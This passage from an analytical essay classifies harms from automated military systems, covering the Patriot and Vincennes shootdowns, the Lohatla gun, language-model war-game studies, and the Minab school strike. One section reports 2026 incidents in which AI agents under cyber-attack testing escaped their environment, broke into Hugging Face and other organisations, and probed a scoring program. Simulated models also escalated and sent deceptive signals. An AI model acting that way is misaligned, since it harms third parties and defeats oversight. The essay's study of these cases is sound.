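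Both shootings count as machine-originated harms because a computer's mistake set them off and nobody wanted to kill the three airmen. But Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified what it tracked. Developers didn't fully correct the problem in later software, and crew training didn't cover it. The air defence branch had taught its soldiers a habit of "trusting the system without question". Hawley's diagnosis is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have also studied this tendency in experiments.

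US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and was not negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army's board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called the Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Both findings can be true, because the soldiers at the console did what the Army had taught them but didn't know how often the computer could be wrong. Some of the people who developed and tested the system did know, which makes their part in it close to reckless.

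### What the *Vincennes* displayed

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles, and records what it detects. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the tapes and the crew's memories conflicted on the most important points.

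| | What the system recorded at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The transponder error came first. An operator aimed a query at the airliner as it left the airfield. The area his equipment queried didn't follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship. The operator announced a possible F-14, and somebody put that label on one of the captain's large displays. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to show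 that he had heard.

When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a crewman began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the line was free and was shouting by the end, although his own screen would have shown the altitude rising. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the reports without checking his own console. The captain was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the large displays couldn't show altitude. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft.

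The investigators could not fully explain the altitude reports. The crewman might have read out the distance, which really was falling, and others might have taken it for the altitude. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit that belief. Memories were also unreliable afterwards. One man recalled seeing 7,800 feet on his screen, but the tapes show that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

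In *The Fog of War*, Samuel Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. He says that the *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The computer then matched the airliner with a track from another American ship, changed its number to 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier, far away over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

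The official timeline partly supports this. At about the right moment, an operator briefly called up track 4474, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Cox describes a different problem, in which an old number was reassigned to a new aircraft. The timeline entry can't prove that the captain asked about the wrong number. If he did, the machine contributed more to the deaths than the official account says, because it reassigned the number during the fight and the crew didn't notice.

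Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, wrote that the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this item alone would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was closing fast and hadn't answered any warnings. The investigating admiral wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his computers. These officers were judging their own service. They found nobody culpable and held Iran partly or mainly responsible. Cox says that the public version of the investigation report at first omitted that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters.

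People killed by mistake here, and the machine contributed mostly by not stopping them. The captain chose a target, and the missiles hit it. On the official account, Aegis did nothing that its users had not told it to do, so the case barely qualifies as machine-originated harm. Its designers were partly responsible because a query did not follow the aircraft as it moved, and the main display lacked the one figure that would have contradicted what people were shouting. Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed, but he recommended changing the design of its displays.

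Trust in the machine caused harm on a different ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its superior radar, had a better picture than he did. Unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt their computer, the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe theirs.

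### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, was one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line facing north. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that technicians had just finished repairing it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). When the crew fired it, the mount swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed the barrels along the row of guns.

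The first newspaper accounts described a much longer event than the official ones did. In *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote that the gun swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until it had emptied both of its 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. In *Software acquitted*, Engelbrecht (2008) reports him as saying that the gun fired eight shells in two seconds. These two official figures are hard to reconcile, because eight shells in an eighth of a second would be 64 a second, far too fast for such a gun. Perhaps the two seconds included the swing. Both durations are too short for anyone to have intervened.

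Soon after the accident, ITWeb reported that the military was investigating a possible software glitch. In January 2008 an army board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the selector lever for the hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a pin had also failed on the same kind of gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. If those guns were already damaged before the exercise, a line of eight picked at random from the 48 would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

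The police investigation agreed with the board that neither software nor human negligence was to blame. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the gun had no end-stops in place, the barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. He said they would also have cut the mount's electrical and hydraulic power. His argument is compatible with the finding that a part broke, since missing end-stops could have let that failure kill nine people, but it conflicts with the finding that nobody was negligent. The board had an interest in that finding, since it belonged to the army whose soldiers had repaired and set up the gun, and it blamed a manufacturer it didn't name.

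If the board was right, the gun at Lohatla no more decided to turn than a car does when its steering breaks, so it is misleading to call the incident an early case of a robot killing soldiers, as writers on autonomous weapons often have. It is still the clearest of the three cases of harm originating in a machine, because nobody at Lohatla meant to hit anything to the left, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* meant to destroy an aircraft and the Patriot crews meant to destroy a missile. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The board's account doesn't leave one, since the board said that the manufacturer knew about an earlier failure and kept quiet.

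### Language models in war games

All of these machines had narrow jobs, and engineers could tell afterwards which criterion, display or pin had failed. A *language model* is harder to diagnose. It is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers usually then tune it to follow instructions. When a user describes a situation, it produces text that may recommend an action. No engineer has written a rule that determines what it will recommend in a border crisis, so researchers have to describe one to it and see how it responds.

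*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model played the leaders of eight imaginary countries. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety tuning. They ran each model ten times from a neutral situation, ten times from an invasion and ten times from a cyberattack.

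All five models escalated, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms even when the game began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base was the most violent model, and its stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." That sentence should be read with caution, because GPT-4-Base has no safety tuning. Such a model continues whatever kind of text it seems to be in, and nobody would sensibly use one to help run military operations. The arms build-ups are more worrying because they also appeared in the tuned models that people use.

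Those models are several generations old. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, sent a signal and chose an action from a long list of options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The signal didn't have to match the action, and the models sometimes used it to deceive.

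Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 20 of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. No model gave in or withdrew, and losing sides at most reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a fixed deadline, so a planner who had tested it only without a deadline would have underestimated how readily it escalates.

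There are good reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast. Payne wrote high-stakes crises in which nuclear weapons were available. He also built in accidents that sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, and these happened in most of the games. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample. A model also loses nothing when an imaginary city is destroyed, and it was trained on a lot of fiction and strategic theory in which crises go nuclear. Above all, people didn't play the same games, so the result can't show that the models were more warlike than human players would have been.

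Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues made that comparison with older models in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they shifted with changes to the scenario and instructions. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. A real team of pacifists would presumably have behaved differently. This is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting what an enemy might do, even if the tool's average answer looks sensible.

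Nobody has died because of these games. For that to happen, someone would have to give a model a role in a real crisis, and someone would have to act on its output. The first step is now plausible because the Pentagon has put a language model into Maven. If an officer follows a model's advice to strike, the officer makes the decision, but the model has contributed a bias towards force that nobody asked for. Norbert Wiener expected trouble from machines that learn war by playing war games, though he was thinking of programs trained to win. Language models can pick up that bias from training text unrelated to the task.

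### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026 AI agents did damage that no one had ordered, though not in a war. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, inside an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

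METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and to a lesser extent to steal the answers.

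OpenAI used the score only to measure the agents' skill. The agents investigated the score for its own sake, which led them into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Their assignment included carrying out attacks, but not on Hugging Face. Their focus on the score is close to the "nominal victory on points" that Wiener feared from a machine in a war game.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had done something similar. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the tests had been misconfigured. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. That month, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models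 After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

These incidents show that an agent can pick a target its users never gave it. None was an act of war. No state ordered them, the companies were running tests, and no deaths are recorded.

It is hard to say how often this would happen. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to measure it in a simulation that put no real organisation at risk. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had requested it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so the figures don't describe the product that ordinary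 customers get. But an armed force that wanted an agent to attack networks would also need those filters off.

Machines contributed more to these incidents than to the Patriot shootings. The Patriot's computer misidentified an aircraft using criteria that engineers had written, and a soldier then fired. No engineer wrote a rule that sent the agents to Hugging Face, and no person approved the break-in. People did train the agents to pursue scores, assign about 1,200 of them to hacking tasks and rely on barriers that failed. They chose to run a risk, though not to attack the company, and since July every developer and every armed force has known about that risk.

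## Telling the two apart, and the Minab school strike

Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft because a computer mislabelled the aircraft and the Army had taught the crews to trust the computer. Classifying this as a human or machine failure requires a rule for mixed cases, and researchers have proposed several. The choice has mattered a great deal since 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, when a missile strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Commentators have blamed AI, intelligence analysts, commanders and the defence secretary, often relying on the same facts.

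### Labels for entity, intent and timing

The most thorough sorting scheme comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,612 descriptions of risks from 65 published classifications and gave each description three labels.

| Label | What it records | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether a decision or action by a person or by an AI system causes the harm | Human 39%, AI 41%, other or ambiguous 20% |
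| Intent | Whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, unspecified 31% |
| Timing | Whether the harm comes before or after deployment of the system | Before 13%, after 62%, unspecified 25% |

These shares cover documents added up to March 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the collection has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, but it gives no newer shares.

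The percentages count entries in documents, not events, so the near tie between humans and AI isn't evidence that the two are about equally dangerous. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as its source presented it, without judging how likely it was. A drone swarm that has never existed can get an entry from every document that mentions it, while the murders in Kherson get none unless an author described that sort of attack. The two-point gap between AI and humans is also only about 30 entries. The average document supplied 25, so one or two more documents could reverse it.

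The labels are more useful for thinking about a single event, because they separate who acted from whether the outcome was intended. The drone pilots in Kherson were humans who acted intentionally, while the crew of the *Vincennes* were humans who killed the airliner's passengers unintentionally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably count as AI and intentional, since the break-in was a step towards a goal they were pursuing. The break-in was a machine-originated harm because no person had asked for it.

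The repository's definition of intent is a problem in war because it covers both deaths that people aim at and deaths they only foresee. A commander who bombs a militant's house and expects 15 neighbours to die has brought about an expected outcome while pursuing a goal. The neighbours' deaths would therefore get the same "intentional" label as the killings in Kherson, where the civilians were the target.

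### Harm without a culprit

Before the repository existed, most writers on AI risk used two categories, misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. They proposed also examining the incentives that made that step likely. *Structural harm* comes mainly from incentives and competition, with no single ill-intentioned user or faulty machine behind it.

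Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables meant that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This pushed governments towards a general war even though they were mostly acting defensively. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology could contribute to millions of deaths while running as designed, with no accident or misuse.

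Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest recognising such cases by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a kinder user or a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, the older categories are adequate. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set it off.

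Their example from AI is less clear-cut. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was considering cutting their unit. Competition explains why the engineers took the risk, but they presumably knew that switching off the brake was dangerous. A harm can therefore have a structural cause and also result from recklessness.

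Armies are under similar pressure. Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. If an adversary reasons the same way, both may end up with weapons neither wanted. Such risks get little space in the literature. Slattery and colleagues found that 21% of the documents discuss competitive dynamics, but only 1% of all the entries are about them.

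### Krueger's objection

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the two older categories for a different reason, that negligence fits neither. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about AI catastrophes that could end humanity, but its argument also applies to smaller harms. The word "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses people who ignored an obvious risk. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the harm. Krueger expects most of the danger to come from people in between, who are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone else for a large benefit to themselves.

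Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied in the comments that "accident" can have the opposite effect. The word seemed to him to invite blame when a product fails. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing for them. "Structural", the word Krueger prefers, sounded to him as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that without the structural description, people would think developers just needed to be more careful and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

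Shah is right about aviation, where calling a crash an accident doesn't stop anyone from looking for a culprit. In war, the people who choose the word are often the ones who would otherwise get the blame. The law professor Crootof (2026) gives American examples in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. The United States called its 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident". It called its 2021 strike on ten Afghan civilians, seven of them children, a "tragic mistake". Krueger's suspicion of the word "accident" seems more justified in war than in aviation.

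Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, suggested asking only whether the people who turned the system on wanted the outcome. Krueger replied that a known side effect isn't an accident. A workable test can satisfy both men if it has one question about what people wanted and another about what they knew.

### A test in four questions

An investigator can put these questions to any harm that involves an AI system or another automated machine:

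1. **Did anyone directing the system aim at this harm?** If so, it is deliberate use. It is also misuse if it broke the law of war or wronged the victims.
2. **If not, did the system work as designed on bad input?** If so, the harm comes from human error, because people supplied the false information or failed to correct it.
3. **Was its error known and accepted?** If so, it is reckless use, whether the error began in the data or in the machine. The officers who reportedly accepted that one in ten of Lavender's names was wrong belong here.
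4. **Did it act outside its instructions?** If it broke down, misread correct data or did something nobody had asked for, the harm is machine-originated. The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example.

In the question about aims, "this" refers to the harm that actually occurred. The crew of the *Vincennes* aimed at what they believed was a fighter jet, so they didn't aim to kill the 290 civilians who died. The answer can also differ between victims of the same strike, as it did when the Israeli army bombed one house containing a militant it was looking for and another containing a man it had misidentified.

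Bad input and a machine's own mistake can be hard to tell apart, because both produce a result that nobody wanted. A practical check is to ask whether the mistake would have happened with accurate data. If not, the input was at fault. The Patriot might well not have shot down the Tornado if the aircraft's transponder had worked, but the system's own criteria made a descending aircraft look like a missile, so the case belongs partly to each category.

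Negligence counts as human error here, because a negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that they should have noticed. Classifying a case as reckless use requires evidence that somebody knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. It is also human error when people misread correct data from a machine, as happened on the *Vincennes* according to the official account.

Identifying structural harm requires the extra check that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed. If other people in the same jobs would have made the same choices under the same pressure, the harm is at least partly structural, whatever the answers to the four questions.

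### How a school stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") primary school in Minab taught boys and girls in separate rooms. The news agency AP reconstructed the attack and found that the school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A playground and sports markings also appeared.

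In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note had no effect because the tool had no link to the official target database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts looked at the building several more times, but nobody changed the entry, which still described it as an Iranian naval facility.

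The label in the database was probably a more important error than the old satellite pictures that reports often blame, because people who were told that a building belonged to a naval base had no particular reason to wonder about a fence. The New York Times put the age of the imagery at seven years. If the planners' pictures dated from 2019, they would have shown the fence and the second entrance, which were there in 2016.

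Officials told Bloomberg that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war began, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. CNN's sources said that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening sites first. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays their claim that fixed sites such as the school went largely unchecked. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target and remained highly confident that it was military. Central Command's civilian-harm team, by then cut to one person, did not review it.

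On the morning of 28 February, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to collect their children. One father came at once for his ten-year-old son. He offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), half an hour after state media announced that schools across the country were closing. AP's analysis of satellite images shows that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

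### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's general prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | 123 identified by name |
| Iranian state media, in one version | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, in another version | 182 | 168 |
| American press reports, March 2026 | At least 165 or at least 175 | "Many" or "scores" |

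The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks it down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, although this count includes more boys than girls. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says the investigative outlet Drop Site News also counted 156 dead, including 120 children, after interviewing parents, teachers and rescuers.

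Airwars spent months checking identities in public sources and named 157 people. AP reports that state media put the total killed at 168, which is the top of Airwars' range. CNN reports that state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. The second version is hard to believe because it includes 45 more children than Airwars could name, and nobody has explained who they were. Someone probably mistook the total for the number of children. The figure has become a national symbol, and Iran's footballers wore it on pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

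The prosecutor works for the Iranian state, which has used the deaths in its propaganda, but his figure is lower than the one the state promotes, which makes it more credible. The best estimate is between 156 and 168 dead, about 120 of them children.

### The case against the analysts

In March, before most of these details were public, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the site probably came from a list of fixed targets the United States had compiled over decades, while the military was using AI mainly to find moving or unknown targets. Officials had missed small changes in satellite images, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. Reuters found the school by looking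 through Iranian business listings.

Albergotti concludes that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake and might have caught it. Military experts told him that a target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, so correcting the data would have prevented the mistake. If his sources are right, the strike was human error, because the software passed on an entry that people had failed to correct.

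Palantir, which makes Maven, takes a similar position. It says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. After the strike, according to Bloomberg, it developed functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for contradictions. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned, since a company can add a feature it never promised.

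Albergotti wrongly treats the origin of the target as settling the role of AI. Even if a target comes from an old list, new software can change how many targets officers have to check and how quickly. Albergotti himself reports the worry that reviewers won't keep up, and Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the programme that produced Maven, warned him about becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

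### The case against relying on Maven

Bloomberg's sources say the Pentagon's investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab school strike, as reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. According to The New Indian Express, some military personnel had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent information.

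This would be an unusual form of automation bias. The Patriot crews accepted a label their computer displayed. At Minab, if Bloomberg's sources are right, people took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Maven wasn't meant to find such flaws. Each reviewer might then check a little less thoroughly, relying on a safeguard that didn't exist.

Whether that makes the deaths machine-originated depends on what Maven was meant to do. If the military ordered software that would flag old entries and Maven failed to flag this one, the machine contributed an error. If nobody ordered that function, the mistake belonged to the people who assumed Maven had it, or to those who trained them. No published account describes Maven or a language model deciding on its own to attack the school, and Admiral Cooper of Central Command says that humans made the final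 decisions.

A later strike in the same war may be an example of a machine failing to follow instructions. On 1 September an explosion killed five civilians at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak. A letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Navy aircraft had launched six weapons at a nearby communications complex and that one missed. If a guidance fault caused the miss, the deaths originated in a machine, though an investigator would still have to ask who had approved an attack so close to a wedding. The preliminary findings on Minab, by contrast, suggest that the missile hit the building it was sent to.

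### The case against the Pentagon's leaders

Crootof thinks the argument should be about the Pentagon's bad process for choosing targets, and its removal of the people whose job was to improve that process, rather than about AI. From 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 staff to reduce civilian harm. They could draw on a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then eliminated the posts. Crootof expects AI to make existing errors happen faster and more often, and thinks bad data probably led to the Minab strike.

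Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, supports part of her case. He told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and mosques that American forces must not strike, and that these lists were well known to be out of date. Hegseth's decision was reckless if he knew this and made the cuts anyway, and negligent if he never asked what the staff did.

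The cuts can't be the whole explanation, however. The analyst's 2019 note went unread for seven years, including when the civilian protection staff were in place. Congress's auditors criticised the target database in 2020. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. The problem looks structural because it persisted under several defence secretaries. But a full team might still have caught the error in February 2026, and Hegseth decided to do without one.

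### The case against the commanders

CNN reported in July that, according to three sources, alerts in the targeting system marked some Iranian entries as years out of date and in need of checking, and senior commanders approved strikes on such entries anyway. Two of the sources, cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. This account would change the classification. A White House official replied that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

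On this account, the strike was reckless use. That requires only that the commanders knew they were accepting a serious risk of hitting civilians, not that they knew this building was a school. Suppose that 500 of the first 1,000 targets were based on old entries, and that one old entry in 100 described a building that had since become civilian. Approving them all unchecked would put about five civilian buildings on the strike list. The real numbers are not public, but a commander who knows that hundreds of entries are old can work out that some are probably wrong.

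CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the system was warning people that entries were old, it is strange that everyone stayed confident and that some expected Maven to give the warning. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in the database but not on reviewers' screens, or if so many entries carried an alert that people stopped paying attention to them. In the second case, the commanders would still have known about the risk.

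Human rights organisations have reached legal conclusions without establishing what the commanders knew. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to meet an attacker's duty under the law of war to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International called the attack unlawful on similar grounds, and both conclusions are compatible with negligence.

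A United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to hold American forces responsible and to call the attack indiscriminate and a war crime, according to Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the Tehran Times is an Iranian newspaper with an interest in the result. If the mission is right, the attack was more than an honest error, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind in somebody. The attack would then most naturally count as reckless use. It would count as misuse only if somebody had aimed at the civilians, and none of these accounts contains evidence that anyone did.

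### The facts that would decide it

Each explanation predicts something that should be in the Pentagon's files.

| Explanation | Class | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts missed the change and reviewers acted in good faith | Human error | No alert about the school's entry reached the people who approved the strike |
| Commanders ignored warnings | Reckless use | An alert on that entry, or on many like it, and an officer who saw it and went ahead |
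| Leaders removed the safeguards | Reckless use or negligence | What Hegseth's advisers told him about the effect of the cuts |
| Staff relied on Maven to find errors | Human error, or machine-originated harm if finding them was Maven's job | The contract, the training materials and the software's logs |
| Any command would have made the mistake under this pressure | Structural harm | Similar errors under other commanders and in earlier campaigns |
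| Someone chose to attack a school | Misuse | A planner or commander who knew what the building was |

It would also help to know exactly where the missile was aimed and whether the command vetted the target, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. In March, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* described the strike as intended for a nearby Guard facility, which leaves open the possibility that a missile went astray. The old database entry makes this unlikely, but the coordinates would rule it out. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether it took place.

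The Pentagon has released none of this. Its investigators submitted an initial report to Central Command in April, and in October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it back until after the congressional elections of 3 November. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike, and has suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". As of 22 November, officials had still not named the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic.

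Congress has had little success in forcing the matter. On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to refer a resolution to impeach Hegseth to a committee, effectively killing it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). One charge was that he had ignored laws meant to limit civilian casualties. Draft defence bills in both chambers would compel the Pentagon to hand over its findings.

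The evidence so far best supports human error as the explanation for how the school got on the list, since the accounts from Semafor, AP, the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg all include an outdated entry. The evidence that it stayed there through recklessness is weaker because it depends on CNN's three unnamed sources, but it is specific and the Pentagon hasn't refuted it. The explanation that the harm originated in the machine has the least support. Maven may have made the campaign faster and its users less careful, but nobody has shown that it did anything other than what its users directed it to do.

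## How conflict between factions drives deliberate use

The officers who used Lavender and Maven already had enemies when they got the software. A *faction* is an organised group, such as a state, party, ethnic movement or armed group, that competes with others for power. Competition leads factions to arm out of fear, rush weapons into use, and gain allies who pass on equipment and skills. Some researchers also expect AI to let a small group seize power without the soldiers and officials it would need today.

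### Why two frightened factions both arm

When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, some neighbouring peoples went to war and others didn't. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993), the MIT political scientist Barry Posen proposed that once a central government collapses, each group has to protect itself, and its preparations look like a threat to its neighbours. They prepare in turn, and everyone ends up less safe, which is known as the *security dilemma*. Posen argued that old hatreds can't explain why only some groups fought.

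Suppose two factions, North and South, share a country whose government has just collapsed. Each must decide whether to buy armed drones. The table shows how safe each would be, from 0 to 10, with North's score first.

| | South holds back | South arms |
|---|---|---|
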